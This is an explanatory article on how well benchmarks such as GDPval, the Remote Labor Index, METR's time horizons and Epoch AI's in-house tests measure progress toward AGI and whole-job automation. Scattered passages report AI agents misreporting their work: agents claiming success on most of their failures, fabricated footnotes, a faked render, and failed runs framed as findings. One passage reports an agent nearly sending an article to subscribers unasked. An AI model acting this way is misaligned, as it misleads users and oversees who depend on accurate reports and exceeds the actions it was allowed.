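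An Epoch AI article explains why automating tasks need not automate the job. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mostly by thinking up questions in advance. If AI became better at this, the staff would concentrate on the remaining hard part, which is following up on a guest's answers during the conversation. Forecasters who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task will therefore tend to expect automation too early. The author still expects AI to take over the whole job eventually. But when the author tried AI on three work tasks, it completed none of them well enough to use, which showed how much remained to be done in early 2026.

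A system with a perfect score on GDPval could still fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". In GDPval, a person decides what needs doing, writes it down and collects the files before the model starts. Managers, who are among the best-paid people on GDPval's list, do much of this in a real workplace. The benchmark also excludes physical work, which is most of what many people are paid for. A system that met the charter's definition should do well on GDPval, so a low score would be evidence against AGI. But a system could score highly and still need people to give it every task and check the results.

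## Whole projects and whole jobs

GDPval gives a model one well-specified task at a time, but employers hire people for whole jobs. In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed a standard for human-level AI based on whole jobs. His employment test, intended to replace the Turing test, measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Machines need only be able to do the jobs, so the share can rise without anybody losing work. Nilsson hoped for general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people can, rather than a separate machine for each job.

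In a 2022 interview, Sam Altman set the standard as a "median human" you could hire as a co-worker. He had in mind a remote colleague who works only on a computer and could learn to be a doctor or a good programmer. The median human can't draw up a company's accounts today, but might after some years of training. The standard is therefore much higher if it includes what such a person could learn, as Altman's examples suggest it does.

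Neither standard has a ready-made test. The nearest measurements come from giving AI whole freelance projects or the regular work of a real organisation.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mainly from work that freelancers had already done for pay. Each of its 240 projects has a brief, the input files and the finished product that a professional delivered (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). One client wanted a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recording of the voiceover. Other projects involve architecture, product design, music, data analysis and computer games.

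The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. Most of the freelancers came from the platform Upwork, where they had completed 89 jobs on average.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so evaluators now judge each product as a whole.

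Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo as much as a $5,000 animation. To measure savings, Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if a client always uses the cheapest method that works:

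autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total cost using only people)

Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $1,800 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $20. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is 9%.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at the launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Some early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

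Better models account for only part of the rise. The organisers also gave the newer models a better harness, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip where needed. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because Fable 5 costs more per word and would have run out of money on too many projects with the smaller budget. The July round predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what AI could do by the end of the year.

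Even so, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored far lower on RLI than on GDPval. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI.

### Why projects lag behind tasks

RLI projects are longer than GDPval tasks, which take a professional a median of five hours, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

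The kind of work matters more. GDPval's tasks come from salaried occupations and often end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many RLI projects are in 3D modelling, video, audio and design, where an agent has to use professional software and judge the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks focused on software, research and writing, which models already did fairly well.

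A project also fails if one important part of it is bad. In one project, a client supplied a scanned plan and photographs of a home and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. In another project, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too roughly made for a jeweller to accept.

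The same thing happens in office work. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has models search thousands of disorganised files and reconcile the demands of several people. In June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they could find only by combining several sources, and a busy manager could easily miss those details too.

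RLI is not a representative sample of remote work either. It leaves out back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily check on their web platform. This probably lowers the scores, since models are good at programming. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which probably raises them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on RLI and GDPval to come with greater real-world usefulness. But they think the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

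### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's work. In a first informal attempt in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it.

The first task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable parameters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. The second was to write an article from survey results. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. After giving about forty comments over two rounds, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again.

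The third task looked the easiest. Ho usually spends about two hours copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho gave AI a 5% chance of mastering the writing task by the end of 2026 and a 10% chance for each of the others. He thought the chance would reach 50% by late 2027 for the website, by mid-2028 for publishing and around the start of 2029 for writing. He did not expect to lose his job by then, because the tasks he had chosen were not the hardest parts of it.

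Epoch AI has since turned the idea into a series of studies. Staff grade each result by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% each.

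The November round also covered six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gives Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model that scores 82% may leave people with more than 18% of the work, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones and somebody still has to find and correct each mistake. Hong and colleagues write that staff would have rejected or revised every result from the October round if a person had submitted it.

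Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement. In a small experiment on other models, for example, GPT-6 Astra set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic that was meant to follow Epoch AI's style, although it had plenty of examples to follow. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

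These studies cover a handful of tasks at one research organisation, which is weak evidence about accountancy or sales. The selection of tasks also makes a complete failure more likely. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, models will always seem unable to do the ones that remain.

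The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative, because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Automated benchmarks of paid work might not have revealed the gap. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of leading models that had all taken the same twelve benchmarks, including GDPval and three others meant to represent economically valuable work. These four did not form a separate group, and models that did well on them generally did well on the academic tests too. A statistical model with several abilities predicted the economic scores slightly better than a single overall score did, but it also improved predictions for the academic tests.

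### Twenty steps in a row

A small failure rate on each task can add up to a large one on a job. Suppose a job consists of 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and an AI succeeds at each with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the job is

p²⁰

An AI that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete the job 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

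Checking and retrying can make up much of the difference, but only if the AI notices its mistakes. Let c be the share of failed steps that it notices, and suppose that it retries each of those once, with the same chance of success as before. Then

success per step = p + (1 − p) × c × p

| Share of failures noticed | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 36% |
| 28% | 96.3% | 47% |
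| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 100% | 99.75% | 95% |

The figure of 28% comes from real failures. Zapier, which makes software for connecting business applications, reports in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* how often agents claimed success when they had failed. A Claude Opus model did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%, so even the Opus model recognised at most 28% of its failures. Newer models may be better at this, but the November finding that models prefer their own work to better human work gives some reason to doubt it.

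A separate AI checker helps, as the demanding "client" did in the RLI tests, but it may have the same weaknesses as the worker. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. A judge would have to open and inspect the 3D model itself to notice that GPT-5.5 had faked the bathroom picture, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D modeling software.

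A human checker can catch more errors, but the time spent checking limits the savings, as it does on GDPval. How much time checking takes depends on the work. Running a program's tests takes seconds, whereas checking a legal argument may take nearly as long as writing it.

The calculation also assumes that failures are spread evenly and at random. If an AI always succeeds at 19 of the steps and never at the twentieth, its average is still 95%, but it never completes the job, however often it retries. If all the failures instead fall in the same 5% of jobs, it completes the other 95%. A 95% average on tasks is therefore compatible with any success rate on whole jobs from 0% to 95%. The flat relationship between length and success on RLI suggests that missing skills matter more there than random errors that add up over a project, so an employer would need to know which tasks an AI fails at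 as well as how many.

Job parity does not require perfection, since people make mistakes too. But an employee who gets something wrong in the first week can usually be corrected once and do it right from then on. Am I Stronger Yet's *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, gives the example of a support specialist at a software company. The specialist has to learn about new features and faults as they appear, decide when a problem needs someone else and know whom to ask. The specialist needs these skills throughout the job, so they are easily left out of a list of separate tasks.

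A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) gives results for 18 models. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If Fable 5.2's failures were independent, it would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time. It would still be far more useful than a model that failed on most days, particularly if a colleague could step in when it failed.

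### Employment figures as a proxy

If AI could do whole jobs, the effect might appear in employment figures. One advantage of these figures is that developers cannot train a model to score well on them.

Even so, a fall in white-collar employment would be weak evidence of job parity. Higher interest rates or a correction after excessive hiring could slow recruitment even if AI had no effect.

The figures also reflect adoption, which can lag behind AI's abilities or get ahead of them. For example, employers might cut hiring because they expect AI to be able to do the work soon.

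Growing demand can also keep employment figures from showing how much work AI has taken over. If AI halves the time an analyst needs for a report, and clients then order twice as many reports, the firm needs as many analysts as before, even though AI has taken over half the work on each report. Regulation can have the same effect. Where the law requires a licensed person to sign off a prescription or a set of accounts, that person keeps the job even if an AI does everything up to the signature.

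Employment figures are therefore better for measuring AI's effect on workers than for judging when AGI arrives. They would be a more useful proxy if researchers compared similar firms with and without AI, and checked whether those that adopted it produced as much with fewer people. This would separate AI's effect from that of the wider economy, though it would still measure only the AI abilities that firms used.

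### Generality and physical work

If an AI could do one whole job as well as the people who now do it, employers could rely on it without anyone breaking up the work and correcting the results. That would be stronger evidence of practical ability than any score on single tasks. It would not show that the AI was general, because a company could build a system that did one job, such as handling insurance claims, and nothing else. Even if machines could fill most jobs, each might be able to do only one. Passing the employment test is good evidence of AGI only if the same system does the jobs, as Nilsson wanted. A good version of Altman's test would put one system into several unfamiliar jobs and compare the time it took to become competent with the time a new employee takes.

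Whether an AGI must be able to do physical jobs depends on the definition. Nilsson's test covers ordinary jobs of every kind, and OpenAI's charter definition covers most economically valuable work, much of which people do with their hands. Altman's remote co-worker needs only a computer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, uses an even narrower definition. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs, because it leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Even by this definition, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

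Leaving out physical work makes sense when the question is about intelligence. A person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent, and an AI might fail as a plumber only because nobody has built a good enough robot. But physical jobs also involve thinking. An electrician in an old house has to work out where the cables run, notice what an earlier owner did wrong and change the plan when a wall turns out to be solid. A test limited to computer work leaves out these abilities along with the manual ones.

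## METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Many forecasts of AGI start from this trend, because hours of human work are easier to interpret than points on an exam.

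A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster, and the time they take does not affect the horizon.

### Timing people, testing models and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. For example, a person takes three seconds to pick out a certain type of file from four file names, 56 minutes to convert data from one format to another using only examples to work out the rules, and eight hours to make a stock-trading simulator run 30 times faster.

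METR first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. It recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

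Each AI model then attempted each of the same tasks about eight times, working alone with software tools. METR counted every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, it set the pass mark at the level people had reached.

Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but METR replaces its estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time:

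p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

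| Length of task for people | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 14% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |

### Why the 80% horizon is far shorter

This model's 80% horizon is only 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the length for any success rate:

t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. Halving the length of a task multiplies a model's odds of success by only about 1.8, so raising the odds from even to four to one, or 80%, takes 2.3 halvings, which divides the length by five.

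*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a simpler model, in which an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio is lower, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so models fail some short ones too.

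At very high reliability, the estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 8 minutes on the logistic curve and 23 minutes on the half-life curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, explains that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. No such collection exists. The author adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

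### From one hour to 27

When METR published the method in March 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over the whole period.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these five:

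| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

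On the new tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old ones. The rate was faster because changing the tasks lowered the estimates for early models and raised them for recent ones. Better models cannot explain the difference, since both figures cover much the same models over the same years.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that, before the release, a METR staff member had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After the release, that guess looked far too low. According to the same post, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. METR was running out of hard enough tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged collection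 "nearly saturated". METR stopped adding models to the old chart after Claude Mythos in May.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. The 24-hour guess now looks close, but the new figure comes from different tasks, so it isn't a clean test of the guess.

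A doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, also put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding) used a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

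### Extrapolating to a month and a year

If horizons keep doubling every d months, the time to get from 27 hours to a target length is

months = d × log₂(target / 27)

A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, which takes about 2.6 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, which takes about 6.2 doublings. The table also covers a target of an 80% success rate, assuming that the 80% horizon remains a fifth of the 50% horizon.

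| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months | 18 months |
| One month, 80% success | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| One year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

Counting from November 2026, the earliest of these dates falls around September 2027 and the latest in late 2031. METR's measurements supply the starting point and the rate, but forecasters have to choose the target. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month. New employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a month-long horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. The researcher Richard Ngo had also argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for each task would exceed human performance at founding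 companies and making scientific discoveries. These are reasonable arguments about work, but METR's trend has no special feature at 167 hours, the length of a working month. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to complete year-long projects 80% of the time can accept all of METR's figures and still arrive at a date nearly two years later at the new rate, or about three and a half years later at the old one.

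The original paper's central estimate for reaching a month-long horizon was mid-2029. The paper also gave even odds of reaching it in 2027 or earlier if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The new doubling time is in line with that faster trend.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues thought slower growth in computing power could lengthen it and automating AI research could shorten it. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. If an AI could do any task a person can, however long, its success rate would not fall to 50% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR's data provide little evidence of when or how sharply the curve would bend, and *Time horizon limitations* notes that changing this assumption alone can move one well-known forecasting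 model's date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, which makes a skill easier to train, as it does in mathematics. Progress on them might therefore be weak evidence of progress on work whose quality is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction. The November update included some hard-to-check tasks that matter for automating AI research.

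In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

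It is hard to tell how bad the result on test design is without knowing how many proposals from people the same staff would accept, since most research ideas fail, whoever proposes them. But the result fits Epoch AI's finding, also from November, that models tend to rely on their first attempts at research and have trouble identifying what matters. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may close. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, often a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

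METR had already moved in this direction before the update. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), included one task that requires open-ended research and a written report, and another that tests reasoning about concepts. Results like these do not fit naturally on the time-horizon chart. If a person might take 20 hours to design a useful test and a model produces a useless one in five minutes, the failure shows that the model lacks some ability the task needs, but not that its time horizon is below 20 hours.

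### Few long tasks and wide error bars

The chart has always had the least data around the time horizons of the best models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original collection had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

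Long tasks take a lot of work to build and even more to time. A commenter on the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* writes that the incomplete set of human completion times took several researcher-years to collect. The commenter expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length and the results to become less valid, because few tasks that take people more than 16 hours are fully self-contained.

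With so few tasks, the estimates are imprecise. METR first put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Time horizon limitations* says it is unclear whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that there is little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

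METR replies that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon and is much more certain. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error that affects all of them equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move each extrapolated date by about four months at the new rate or eight at the old, less than choosing a different target would.

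The reply is weaker if the errors affect only the long tasks. If METR's researchers think a task takes people 16 hours when it takes eight, every model that has reached that range appears to have improved more than it has, and the trend seems to speed up. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this possibility about the acceleration in 2025. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the tasks added in November as estimates too, so the same doubt applies to the 27-hour figure.

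### Whether length measures difficulty

The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the original tasks, human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success. But success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from freelance programming jobs, success did not correlate with a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. *Time horizon limitations* concedes that the measure doesn't suit every collection of tasks and has no explanation for the SWE-Lancer result.

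Even on METR's own tasks, difficulty rises unevenly with the time humans need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This undermines the middle of the chart, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than the recent part.

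### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the software tasks contrived and unrealistic. METR has long acknowledged that real work can rarely be scored automatically and often involves other people, limited resources and changing circumstances. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This is some reassurance about the trend, though even the messiest of these tasks could be scored automatically.

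Time horizons vary much more with the type of work. A follow-up study by METR found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. *Time horizon limitations* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours for the leading model on METR's scale. But Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas METR's own measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. Dividing by five to estimate the 80% horizon gives a little over five hours, which would reduce the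 gap with OpenAI's figure from 133-fold to about 27-fold. Even that gap suggests that the chart is a poor guide to the length of everyday research tasks an AI can take over.

### Who the human baseline is

Transformer also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals and accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If faster engineers set the baseline, the same tasks would count as shorter and every model's horizon would fall. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

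Familiarity with the work matters more than either. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the staff's times would predict. A horizon therefore compares an AI with a capable newcomer. If the same ratio applied to long tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the software well 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the software only once.

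### What a month-long horizon would show

About half the time, an AI with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks could take a clear written brief and complete, without help, a software project that would take a skilled newcomer a month. A 50% success rate is valuable where a computer can check the result, because a firm can run the AI several times and keep an attempt that works. Much software that now needs a small team would become cheap to produce. Such an AI would also undermine the view, common when METR began, that AI agents inevitably lose their way on long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) itself described AI agents as struggling more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

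A month-long horizon would not mean that firms could hand AI every task that takes less than a month. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this point when horizons were about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into faster work. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Working out how much AI speeds up research requires measuring the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. METR approached that question separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

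The result also would not cover most other work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that few jobs require planning more than a month ahead, so an AI that could do anything a remote worker does in a month could automate much of the economy. But METR's tasks are technical, and a month-long horizon in software would not imply the same horizon in other work. If the horizon for operating a computer by sight were still 40 to 100 times shorter, it would be about two to four hours.

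People also rarely spend a month on a project without talking to anyone, and *Time horizon limitations* notes that none of METR's tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the guidance a manager would give an employee.

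## OpenAI's automated research intern

Asked during a livestream in October 2025 when AGI would happen, Sam Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said the company would define what that meant instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. OpenAI had openly replaced AGI with a proxy. When it published two long posts in September 2026 about automating its own research, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

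### Showing generality and causing it

Automating AI research could be a sign that a system is already general, or it could be a step that soon leads to general AI. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

The claim that automating AI research shows generality rests on how varied the work is. Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any step can hold up the rest. An AI that replaced researchers altogether therefore could not have a serious weakness in any phase.

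Research is much more varied than chess, but an AI may likewise owe its research skill to training aimed at that one activity. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but considers it more urgent to automate AI research and alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards). An AI's success in an occupation its developer trained it for is weaker evidence of generality than success in one the developer did not target.

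The causal claim does not require the automated researcher to be general. An AI that could find better ways to train models but do nothing else would be as narrow as a chess program, yet models trained with its methods might be better at everything. Conversely, an AI that only just met the cognitive definition of AGI might be unable to do AI research, and so do little to speed up progress.

The forecast that an automated researcher would quickly bring the remaining abilities could be wrong even if OpenAI builds one. Based on internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it drives its own development. But he also regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up to larger computers, and says that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. If so, a million artificial researchers sharing the same computers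 would achieve much less than one would expect from their number.

### The goals and their definitions

In October 2025, Pachocki set out two goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI planned to have an AI by September 2026 that had the capabilities of a research intern and would significantly speed up human research. It aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own research projects, by March 2028.

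On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said these included tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition names no test or score, so it is not operational. An AI could qualify whether it finished a third of such tasks or nearly all of them. The definition also drops the significant speed-up mentioned in the original goal, although OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that AI agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

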